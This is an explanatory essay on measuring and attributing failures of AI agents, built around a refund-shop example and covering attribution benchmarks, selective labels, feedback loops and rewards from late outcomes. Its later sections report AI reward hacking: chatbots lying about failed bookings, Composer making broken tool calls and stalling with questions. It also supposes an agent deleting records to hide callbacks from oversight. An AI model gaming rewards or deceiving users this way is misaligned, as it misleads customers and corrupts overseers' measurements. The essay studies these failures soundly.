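Suppose the shop makes the shares a fixed rule and bills the drafting agent's vendor for $60 of every such loss. The vendor could prevent these errors with an extra check that costs $70 per error prevented. The check is worthwhile because each error costs $90, but the vendor would save only $60 and has no reason to pay for it.

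Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), a classic economics paper, shows that changing the percentages can't solve this problem for everyone if only the joint result is visible. For all three parties to take every worthwhile precaution, each must lose a full dollar for every dollar the team loses. Their combined charges then rise by three dollars for each dollar lost, so they can't also add up to the loss. Holmström's solution is to have an outside party collect the difference. In the example, each of the three would pay $90, which covers the loss and leaves $180 for the outsider. The three then have a reason to be careful, but the outsider profits from every failure.

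A developer can subtract 90 points from every AI agent involved because training points, unlike money, don't have to go to someone else when they are taken away. But each agent's reward then also varies with the others' mistakes, which makes it harder to learn from. If a shop can observe each party's work, it is better to penalize each one for its own errors.

### Can a language model find the responsible actor?

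Working out which agent caused a failure is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label 184 failures of systems in which several AI agents work together, to build the Who&When benchmark. For each failure, the experts identified the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the agent that took it. This took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. When language models tried to identify the agent and the step from the logs, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

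Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They blame a later component if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed to, because the system could still have recovered until then. The choice of rule changes who bears the $90 loss.

| Rule | Drafting agent | Checking agent | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive mistake (Who&When) | $90 | $0 | $0 |
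| Missed chance to recover (TraceElephant) | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| Last to touch the case | $0 | $0 | $90 |
| Shapley value | $60 | $15 | $15 |

A method could therefore lose points on one benchmark for an answer that the other counts as correct.

Scores on Who&When have risen a lot since 2025. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) appears to have the best overall results. Its method learns what successful runs look like and passes only the most unusual steps, with their context, to a language model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which traces how a mistake spreads from one step to the next. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects the steps through which agents handed work and information to one another.

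| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best original results, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| EMFA, both parts of the benchmark combined | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| CoLFA, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | 72.3% | 50.0% |

Finding the right step is harder in long logs. EMFA, the best method, found it in 50.0% of failures from the benchmark's automatically generated systems, whose logs average about 9 steps, but in only 32.8% of failures from a hand-built system, whose logs average 52.

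The figures in the table are only roughly comparable. CoLFA's model was given the correct answer to each task, while EMFA's was not. Results also depend on the language model used. In the EMFA paper's comparison, an earlier method called CHIEF found 29.3% of the steps in the hand-built system's logs, but it found 10% and 14% when Luo and colleagues reran it with two other models.

Scores on some other benchmarks are higher. *BLADE* (2026) reports an average of 57.6% for locating the step across five sets of failures, and Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, report 63.3% on the TracerTraj benchmark. Both tests include errors that researchers planted, which can be much easier to find than natural ones. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, located 90.9% of the planted errors in one benchmark but only 27.1% of the natural ones in TraceElephant. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing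 Failure Attribution*, found that a simple classifier could locate 95% to 100% of the planted errors in two systems using only the wording of the agent's reasoning at each step, without comparing that step with the rest of the run.

### Why naming the last step can score 96%

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that attributes every failure to the last step, regardless of what happened. On three sets of failures by customer-service agents, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. No other method they tested on these sets did as well, including a judge based on GPT-4o.

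The rule of always naming the last step does well because of how the researchers assigned the labels. Most of these agents failed by giving up before the task was done, like the agent that never sent the kettle refund. No single action had made success impossible, so the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. Naagarajan and Streif also replayed 596 failures to look for an action that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of them. On failures with such an action, the rule did little better than guessing.

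The 67% to 96% range does not apply to existing benchmarks in general, though other researchers have cited it as if it did. On the two parts of Who&When, the best rule of this kind is right only 12% and 16% of the time, so it can't explain scores of 45% or 50%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far each method exceeds the best such rule. If the failure was that nobody did something, it may be more useful to ask whose job it was than to look for a decisive step.

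### Testing a diagnosis by replay

A log can show that a mistake came before a failure, but not whether the failure would have happened without it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers who attribute a failure to an earlier mistake should restore the system to an earlier moment, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue.

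Their own tests show that restoring a system is easy to get wrong. In a simulation where tools failed at random 20% of the time, runs restored from a saved state diverged from the original in 20 of 24 cases. Five copies of the same saved state always matched one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved state had omitted the position in the random number sequence, and restoring that position removed every divergence.

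In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use replay to score a model's diagnosis. They collected 62 failures from a simulated online retailer's back office, where an agent issues refunds, cancels orders and corrects stock records. They chose tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts, and kept only failures from which it seldom recovered when restarted.

The model being tested is shown the whole run and told that it failed, then picks one step and one replacement action. The program restores the system to the moment before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent finish the task five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, which serves as a placebo. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the rate with the placebo.

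The placebo is necessary because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When the researchers restarted runs from a random step without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A benchmark without a placebo would count those successes as evidence for the diagnosis.

In one failure, an agent handling a late-delivery claim did not correctly send the customer the required email. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo, a score of +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount one step earlier. The agent then failed in all five continuations, compared with succeeding in three of five under the placebo, a score of −60.

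Across all 62 failures, the 13 models scored between +32.3 and +51.3 points. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. None of the 78 pairwise differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. There were five failures that no model repaired. When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol always choose the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

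A high score shows that a model can find a useful correction, but not that the corrected step was the first mistake or that anyone neglected a duty. Each run also has only one agent, so the benchmark doesn't divide responsibility among several. In principle, a developer could do that by replaying the duplicate refund under all eight combinations of corrected and uncorrected actors, then calculating the Shapley shares from the results. But the human approver would have to be simulated too.

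### When nobody can replay the case

A business that uses several agents can estimate how much each actor contributes on average by assigning cases at random. Suppose it has two drafting agents, A and B, and two checking agents, X and Y, and randomly assigns 1,000 cases to each drafter-checker pair. The table shows the share of each pair's cases in which bookkeepers later find a payment error.

| | Checking agent X | Checking agent Y |
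|---|---|---|
| Drafting agent A | 4% | 6% |
| Drafting agent B | 5% | 11% |

The worst pair, drafting agent B and checking agent Y, has an error rate 7 percentage points higher than the best pair, A and X. Replacing A with B adds 1 point when X checks and 5 points when Y checks, an average of 3. Replacing X with Y adds 2 points when A drafts and 6 points when B drafts, an average of 4. These averages are the Shapley shares of the 7-point difference. The plausible range is about 1.5 to 4.5 points for the drafting agents' share and 2.5 to 5.5 points for the checking agents' share.

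If the shop hasn't randomised, it can sometimes use *overlapping handlers* to separate the agents' effects. Suppose drafting agent A has worked with both checking agents, X and Y, but drafting agent B has worked only with Y. The shop can then use A's cases to compare X with Y, and Y's cases to compare A with B, provided that the cases are similar. If A had always worked with X and B always with Y, the shop couldn't separate the drafting agents' effects from the checking agents' effects, however much data it had.

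Even with overlap, adding the effects can give the wrong error rate. When A drafts, the rate is 2 points lower with X than with Y. Subtracting those 2 points from the 11% rate for B with Y predicts 9% for B with X. The true rate is 5%, because X catches most of B's additional mistakes.

Some organisations already assign reviewers almost at random, for example by giving each case to whoever is free. Studies that use this near-random assignment are often called *examiner designs*. Suppose one approver releases 95% of drafts and another releases 85%, and bookkeepers later find wrong payments in 3% of the first approver's cases and 2% of the second's. Per 100 cases, the first approver releases ten more drafts and makes one more wrong payment, so about one in ten of the extra releases was wrong, compared with about one in thirty of all the first approver's releases.

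The calculation assumes that the strict approver would reject every draft that the lenient one rejects. This can fail if reviewers differ in skill as well as strictness. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu, 2022) illustrates the problem with radiologists at US veterans' hospitals who read chest X-rays from emergency departments. Which radiologist read an X-ray depended largely on who was working at the time. The study counted pneumonia as missed if a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within the next ten days.

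Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. This suggests that they were less skilled, since diagnosing more readily would, by itself, lead to fewer misses. Other doctors also treated these patients, but because patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random, each radiologist's patients saw a similar mix of other doctors.

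Comparing individual approvers takes many cases. If 20 equally good approvers each handle 500 cases and 6% of all cases go wrong, the highest and lowest failure rates among them will typically differ by about 4 percentage points through chance alone.

### What the logs must contain

TraceElephant's logs record which component acted at each step, what information it received, what it produced and which tools it used. When Chen and colleagues removed the information each component had received, one method's accuracy in finding the right step fell from 30% to 19%. That information also helps in judging whether someone failed in their duty, since the approver can't be at fault for ignoring a flag that never appeared.

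These logs stop when the run ends, but the bookkeeper finds the duplicate refund three weeks later. To connect that discovery to everyone who handled the case, the shop also needs to record:

- a case number that stays with the refund in the payment system, the accounts and any later contact with the customer
- the agent version or employee behind each action, and the time
- what each actor could see and had the power to stop
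- who first received the case, and every later transfer
- what the later correction changed, and why

If one approver passes difficult drafts to a colleague, the colleague's error rate will rise even if both are equally careful. Comparing approvers by the cases they first received avoids this, because errors in a transferred case then count toward the first approver's record. This comparison requires a record of transfers, which is easy to overlook.

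Small gaps in the records add up. If the shop can link an error to each of the three actors 90% of the time, and the gaps are independent, it can link only 73% of errors to all three.

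## How do an agent's decisions distort the outcomes used to judge it?

Even complete records can mislead, because an agent's decisions affect which outcomes occur and which ones people see. If an agent refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If it tells inspectors where to look, they find faults there and miss the ones elsewhere. Fixing its mistakes can also take staff away from other customers, who then wait longer and call back more often.

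### What a refusal hides

Researchers use the term *selective labels* when an outcome can be observed only after a particular decision. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In its bail example, a court can see whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released them.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls this problem from work for a company that made small loans and wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. Repayment records showed whether the system was right about loans it would have rejected and the officers had approved, but there were no such records for loans it would have approved and the officers had refused.

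The refund shop would have the same difficulty if its agent could grant *instant refunds*, which pay customers before they return the goods. Suppose the agent grants 700 of 1,000 requests, and 35 of those customers keep both the money and the goods. A new version, tested on the same records, would grant 600 of those 700 requests, including 20 of the 35 that ended in a loss, plus 100 that the current agent refused. Nobody knows how many of those 100 would have ended in a loss, so the new version could have lost anywhere from 20 to 120 items. The shop can't tell whether the new version is better, and more records of the same kind won't help.

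An audit that counts only losses also favours strict agents. If the agent refused its 100 riskiest customers too, losses might fall from 35 to 25, but the shop wouldn't see how many honest people it had turned away. D'Amour points out that the errors a lender can observe mostly cost it money, while those it can't observe mostly harm applicants.

The same imbalance affects learning. An agent that wrongly trusts a group of customers will grant their requests, lose some goods and correct itself. If it wrongly distrusts a group, it will refuse everyone in it, and no later outcome will reveal the mistake.

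### Learning from a more lenient decision-maker

*The Selective Labels Problem* offers a partial solution called *contraction*, which relies on some people being more lenient than others. Suppose the shop sends another 1,000 requests, chosen at random, to a lenient employee, who grants 900 of them, and the shop loses 60 items. The shop asks the new agent version to rank those 900 by risk, removes the 200 it considers riskiest, and counts the losses among the remaining 700. If the shop counts 21 losses, compared with 35 under the current agent, the new version appears to be better at choosing 700 customers.

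Contraction works even if the employee noticed things that the records omit, such as an evasive tone on the phone, because the shop counts only outcomes it has seen. But the new version might have granted some of the 100 requests that the employee refused, and contraction can't show how those would have turned out. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the method as a heuristic. Contraction also depends on requests being assigned to employees at random or nearly so, since an employee who gets the easy requests can be lenient with few bad outcomes.

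The shop can also estimate how many items it would lose if it granted every request. The employee's 200 extra grants led to 25 extra losses, or one in eight. If the last 100 requests carried the same risk, the shop would lose about 72 items by granting all 1,000. About 37 of the 300 customers the current agent refused would then have kept the goods, and the other 263 would have returned them. The last 100 requests are probably riskier, because even the lenient employee refused them, so 37 is likely too low.

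Economists have used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to study bail. In one simulation, basing judges' decisions on an algorithm's predictions would have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These estimates also depend on what counts as a good decision, since judges may care about things that the algorithm doesn't predict.

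Many other methods fill in the missing outcomes from similar cases that did get a favourable decision. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) criticizes these methods for assuming that past decisions depended only on recorded information. If the employee refuses customers who sound evasive, those customers are riskier than approved customers with identical records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for an algorithm's performance when decision-makers may know more than the records contain. Getting a single number requires assuming that they know no more than the records contain and that every kind of case had some chance of a visible outcome.

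### Looking where faults have already appeared

A different distortion arises when past findings determine where people look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls. Each day, a police officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols district A if it was red or district B if it was black. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, which makes a return to that district more likely.

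If crime is equally common in both districts, each one's long-run share of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. Starting with ten balls of each colour, district A's share will usually settle between 29% and 71%. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates differ at all, nearly all patrols eventually go to the district with the higher rate, even if the rates are as close as 10% in A and 11% in B.

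With rates that close, B would take a very long time to get most of the patrols. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, the number of black balls has to grow about 30 billion-fold before B gets 90% of the patrols. Early luck is a much more realistic worry. The problem is worse if old records expire, because nobody visits A again once the last red ball has gone. In a simulation that used estimated drug use in two Oakland districts and let old records fade, the district with more estimated drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them.

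A shop could create this loop by having an employee check closed refunds wherever earlier checks had found errors. Suppose the agent gets 10% of card refunds and 11% of bank transfers wrong, and 80 of every 100 checks go to bank transfers. The employee will find about nine errors in bank transfers and two in card refunds, so the agent will seem to get bank transfers wrong more than four times as often. Dividing the errors found in each type by the number of checks of that type gives the true rates. This correction isn't possible in the urn model, which records only the crimes found and not how often the officer looked.

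Ensign and colleagues correct their urn model by discarding some of the crimes that officers find. If the officer goes to district A 90% of the time and district B 10% of the time, the program drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. If the crime rates are equal, both districts then add crimes to the record at the same rate. In their simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares, although the results from a model of the PredPol policing software remained noisy.

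Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. Customers' callbacks could do the same for the shop. Suppose the agent's error rates are 5% for card refunds and 15% for bank transfers, and the shop gives customers' reports and its own findings equal weight. Card refunds should get 25% of the checks, but in the model they get 18%. Both the 18% figure and the correction assume that reports and checks reveal errors at their true rates. They often don't, because many customers never report a failure.

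### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the predicted outcome. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, the refund agent could demand extra paperwork from customers it suspects of fraud. Some honest customers would give up, and the agent might treat their dropped claims as proof that it was right.

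Let θ stand for the settings of a model, let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using it, and let ℓ be the penalty for an inaccurate prediction. The *performative risk* is the average penalty once the model is in use:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it best fits the outcomes its own use produces, so retraining on those outcomes leaves it unchanged.

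An example by Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) recasts it as loan repayment. Half of the applicants are strong and half are weak. The bank predicts that strong applicants will repay with probability 0.5 + θ and weak ones with probability 0.5 − θ. The true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ, so a more confident prediction (a larger θ) widens the gap between the two groups' true repayment probabilities.

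| Model | Predicted repayment, strong and weak | Actual repayment, strong and weak | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect (θ = 0.2) | 70%, 30% | 74%, 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable (θ = 0.25) | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.333) | 83%, 17% | 77%, 23% | 0.183 |

A bank that starts with the model in the first row and keeps retraining it will move from 0.2 to 0.24, then 0.248, and finally to 0.25. The predictions are then exactly right, but a model with exaggerated forecasts has a lower average error, because those forecasts make borrowers behave more predictably. That model is "optimal" only in terms of error. Weak applicants are worse off under it because fewer of them repay.

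Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the penalty function is well behaved enough and small changes to the model have small enough effects on outcomes. Under stronger conditions on the penalty, every stable model is close to an optimal one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives two examples without such conditions. In one, the stable model can be worse than the optimal one by any amount, and in the other, retraining leads to the worst model available.

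If an organisation retrains its agent on late outcomes and the agent stops changing, that is weak evidence that the agent is good, because it may only have adapted to the customers and habits it created. A later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), notes that data from the model in use generally provide no information about how another model would perform after deployment. To find out, the organisation has to use the other model on some cases.

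### Repairs that make other customers wait

Agents can also affect outcomes through the workload of the people around them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews an AI system's drafts and repairs the mistakes that slip through. Cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and each takes a random amount of human time *T*. If the team handles one case at a time, in order of arrival, the average wait before work on a case begins is

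W = λ·E[T²] / (2(1 − λ·E[T])).

The formula contains the average of the *squared* time, which a few very long jobs can dominate.

Suppose one case arrives every two hours on average, so λ is 0.5 per hour. Each case takes exactly one hour by hand. With AI assistance, each takes 0.2 hours of review, and 5% also need 12 hours of rework.

| | Manual | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time, E[T] | 1 hour | 0.2 + 0.05 × 12 = 0.8 hours |
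| Average squared time, E[T²] | 1 | 0.95 × 0.2² + 0.05 × 12.2² = 7.48 |
| Average wait, W | 0.5 × 1 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.5 hours | 0.5 × 7.48 / (2 × 0.6) = 3.1 hours |

AI assistance reduces the team's work by a fifth but makes the average wait six times as long. Only one case in twenty needs rework, but those cases take up about three-quarters of the team's working time. A case that arrives while the team is working on one of them waits about six hours on average for the team to finish.

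The comparison reverses when the team is very busy. Above 0.97 cases per hour, the manual team is so close to capacity that the AI-assisted route's shorter average time matters more than the long repairs. At 1.1 cases per hour, the manual queue would grow without limit unless the shop sent at least 46% of cases through the AI-assisted route. Even if it sent all of them, the average wait would be 34 hours.

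The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody interrupts a repair. If the team could put a 12-hour repair aside whenever a new draft arrived, drafts would wait less than a minute on average, and only the repairs would be slow. The model is therefore most relevant when people can't put a repair aside, as in a software outage.

Long waits can also change the callback rate. Suppose each hour of waiting leads another 1% of customers to ask what is happening, and each question takes 12 minutes to answer. When one case arrives every two hours, about 3% of customers call back because of the wait. When one arrives every hour, the wait rises to 25 hours and the share to 25%. An auditor who treats every callback as an error would conclude that the agent got worse as the shop got busier, even though its error rate did not change. Bartolucci and Vivo mention such repeat contacts as a possible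 extension of their model, which keeps the arrival rate fixed.

Their model also predicts that reviewers will check less when they are busy. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs the rest of the queue θ, an escaped error costs *K*, and review removes the remaining risk at rate κ per hour, a draft is worth checking only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

θ/(κK).

If an escaped error costs $200, time costs $20 an hour, and κ is 2 (meaning an hour's review catches 86% of errors), the threshold is 5%. If congestion triples the cost of time, the threshold rises to 15%. More mistakes then get through and return as rework, which makes the team even busier.

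Bartolucci and Vivo derive these results mathematically and do not test them in a real workplace. In a study by He and colleagues, human review declined as a software company doubled its output. This fits the prediction, but developers may have reviewed less because they had come to trust the code more, and the share of reverts did not rise. Better evidence would come from following individual cases through a support team or a hospital, recording how busy the staff were, how long each person waited and why anyone came back.

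### Deciding some cases at random

The most direct way to learn about refused cases is to grant a few of them at random, which researchers call *exploration*. Suppose the agent would refuse 300 instant refunds, and the shop grants 15 of them (5%) anyway. Two of those 15 customers keep the goods.

Pooling all the grants would give 37 losses in 715 cases, or 5.2%, which is too low because the refused group is barely represented. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by dividing each observed case by the probability that the shop would observe it. The 700 ordinary grants have a probability of 1, so each counts once. The 15 random grants have a probability of 0.05, so each stands for 20 cases. The estimated number of losses if the shop had granted everything is

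35 × 1 + 2 × 20 = 75,

or 7.5%. Ensign and colleagues note that their correction for the urn is a version of the same idea, in which the program discards findings at random instead of giving them less weight.

The large weights make the estimate imprecise. With 15 random grants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, and one more loss would raise the estimate by two percentage points. After twenty weeks, the shop would have 300 random grants, and the range would narrow to about 6% to 9%. If each item costs $40, the shop would lose about $80 a week in goods to learn that most of the customers it refuses are honest.

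Exploration is worth more early, because the shop can apply what it learns to more future cases. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, weighs the losses from learning against its later benefit and arrives at a rule that accepts cases leniently at first and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate.

Weighting works best when the organisation sets the probabilities itself. If it estimates them from old decisions, unrecorded reasons for those decisions can bias the result. Weighting can't help with a kind of case that nobody ever grants, because there are no observed outcomes to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such cases are common, because experts consistently refuse the ones they find obvious.

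A *holdout group* is a random share of cases that the agent never handles, which gives the shop a continuing randomised comparison with its staff or an older version of the agent. A small holdout has to run for a long time. With 5% of the shop's 1,000 weekly cases, it would take about six months to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between callback rates of 6% and 8%. An even split would take about five weeks, but half of the customers would get whichever service turned out to be worse.

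Holdouts reveal little about how AI assistance affects waiting times if both groups share a queue. In the earlier example with one case every two hours, suppose the shop handles a random half of the cases by hand and the other half with AI assistance. Customers in both groups wait 1.9 hours on average, so the experiment shows no difference. But the average wait would be 0.5 hours if the shop handled every case by hand, and 3.1 hours if it used AI assistance for every case. To measure this difference, the shop would have to compare separate teams or alternate between the two methods for weeks at a time.

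### When random decisions are unacceptable

Exploration is easier to defend when either decision would be reasonable and the possible harm is small and reversible. A shop loses little by refunding a few doubtful customers early, but randomly refusing a refund to someone who is entitled to it would be wrong, and probably unlawful in many places. A court should not jail people at random to improve its data, and a hospital should not withhold effective treatment for that purpose.

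An organisation can sometimes randomise whether employees see an agent's advice, and leave every decision to the employees. Suppose they see the advice on a random 1,000 instant-refund requests and not on another 1,000. Without advice, they grant 700 requests, and 35 of those customers keep the goods. With advice, they grant 720, and 33 keep the goods. Let *F* be the number of customers in each group who would keep the goods if paid early. Random assignment makes this number equal on average. Without advice, employees refuse 300 customers, of whom F − 35 would have kept the goods and the other 335 − F are honest. With advice, they refuse 280, of whom 313 − F are honest. *F* cancels when we subtract, so the advice appears to have reduced refusals of honest customers by 22, although with groups this size the difference could easily be chance.

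This calculation assumes that a decision has the same consequences no matter who or what prompted it, and that one customer's treatment doesn't affect another's. It measures only the effect of the agent's advice. What the agent would achieve by deciding alone remains uncertain in cases where it would grant a request that people refused.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this approach to a randomised trial of a risk tool for bail. The tool's recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with either the tool or a language model gave worse results. The language model dates from 2025 at the latest, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. The trial suggests caution about the large gains in the bail simulation, although the two used different algorithms. Dyevre (2026),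 in *Man and Machine*, likewise concludes that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

In some medical decisions, even the advice may be too risky to randomise. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, nobody will know whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns that neither weighting nor filling in the missing outcomes can establish the true outcome for such patients, especially when the doctors' decisions depended on bedside observations they did not record. The paper instead uses experts' judgements of what would have happened. These may be the best evidence available, but the experts may share the mistaken pessimism that led doctors to stop treatment.

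## What happens when an agent is rewarded for late outcomes?

The shop could reward its refund agent for the customer's rating at the end of a chat, or wait and reward it if the customer doesn't call back. Ratings arrive quickly, but the kettle customer gave five stars for a refund that didn't exist. With a reward based on the bank statement, that chat would have counted as a failure. However, a later reward gives the agent more time and more ways to influence the result.

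### Ratings that reward false promises

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the agent to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the agent learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip.

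The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking agent stopped lying about successful bookings but steered more users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use, and only 2% of users would reward the agent for encouraging them to give in. The agent learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while treating everyone else normally. Tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change. A callback count could also miss harm to such a small group. If an agent harmed 20 of the shop's 1,000 weekly customers and half of those 20 called, the ten extra callbacks would be within the normal weekly variation.

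Language models played all of these users, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over longer conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether the harm would grow. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce deception, but they don't measure how often it does so with real customers.

### Rating advice after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the customer's predictions. An immediate rating reflects the value the customer expects, averaged over the situations they believe possible, and the agent can change those beliefs. A rating given after the outcome reflects what happened. For example, falsely telling a customer that a refund has gone through raises the immediate rating, but a later rating would reflect that the money didn't arrive.

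Letting people suffer bad outcomes to improve a chatbot would be slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes. A language model predicts what the customer will decide and what will follow, and the evaluator sees these predictions before rating the chat. The simulator can make mistakes, but the chatbot can't exploit them by making overly optimistic promises, as long as the simulator predicts the outcome without reading the chat.

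The paper also proves that the error from stopping too early shrinks exponentially as the evaluator sees further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day and a daily reward that varies by at most one point, an evaluator who sees 30 days ahead can misjudge the difference between two agents by at most 0.38 points, compared with 9 points for one who sees only the current day. The result depends on the discounting, which gives almost no weight to harm that appears a year later.

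The experiments used chatbots that recommend products, restaurants or online courses. The chatbot sees three options with eight features each, and the customer has to ask about them. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys something that lacks a required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. A larger language model played the customers and the evaluators. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

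| Training signal | Average rating | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A score of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their needs. As training on immediate ratings continued, the ratings rose and the true score fell, which is another example of the surrogate paradox. The other two settings showed the same pattern.

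Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people, each of whom had to find a product with a specified feature.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

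The first row is the most useful for an auditor. People gave the two chatbots almost the same rating at the end of the chat, although one had misled many of its customers.

The later outcome in this study was a single fact that the chatbot couldn't change. A deployed agent could delay the outcome until after it is rated. If the shop waited two weeks before rating the refund chat, the agent would gain little by promising the money tomorrow, but it could gain by telling the customer to allow thirty days. The study also gave non-buyers no new information after the chat, so this kind of hindsight can't correct a chatbot that talks people out of good purchases, which is another case of selective labels.

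### Training on live use

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' reactions. In their March 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, converts users' reactions to it into rewards, updates the model and tests it for new faults. If the tests go well, Cursor releases the update and starts again.

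In a live comparison, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The post gives no margin of error for either figure and doesn't specify how long an edit had to stay to count.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then earns −0.4 on average, so Composer scores higher by making a broken call. Cursor solved this by counting broken calls as failures. A shop would create the same incentive if it left abandoned chats out of its refund agent's record.

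The second exploit was to ask unnecessary questions. Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to postpone risky edits by asking the user to clarify the task. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling sharply and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will object. This is plausible for faults that users notice quickly, but the kettle customer was delighted and so was unlikely to object. Cursor also caught the second exploit by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which suggests that companies shouldn't rely on complaints alone.

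Composer's feedback usually arrives within an hour, so Cursor's results are limited evidence about rewarding agents for outcomes that take weeks. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the verified fixes to agents' merged code came more than a week after the merge. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work for hours between messages from the user.

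### Plans that no overseer understands

A reward based on late outcomes can reinforce any earlier action that helped produce them, including one whose purpose nobody recognised. Suppose the shop matches callers to old cases by phone number. A refund agent with access to customer records could lower its recorded callback rate by deleting phone numbers. An employee who saw one deletion might take it for routine tidying, and the agent would benefit only weeks later, when the customer called back and the shop couldn't match the call to the old case.

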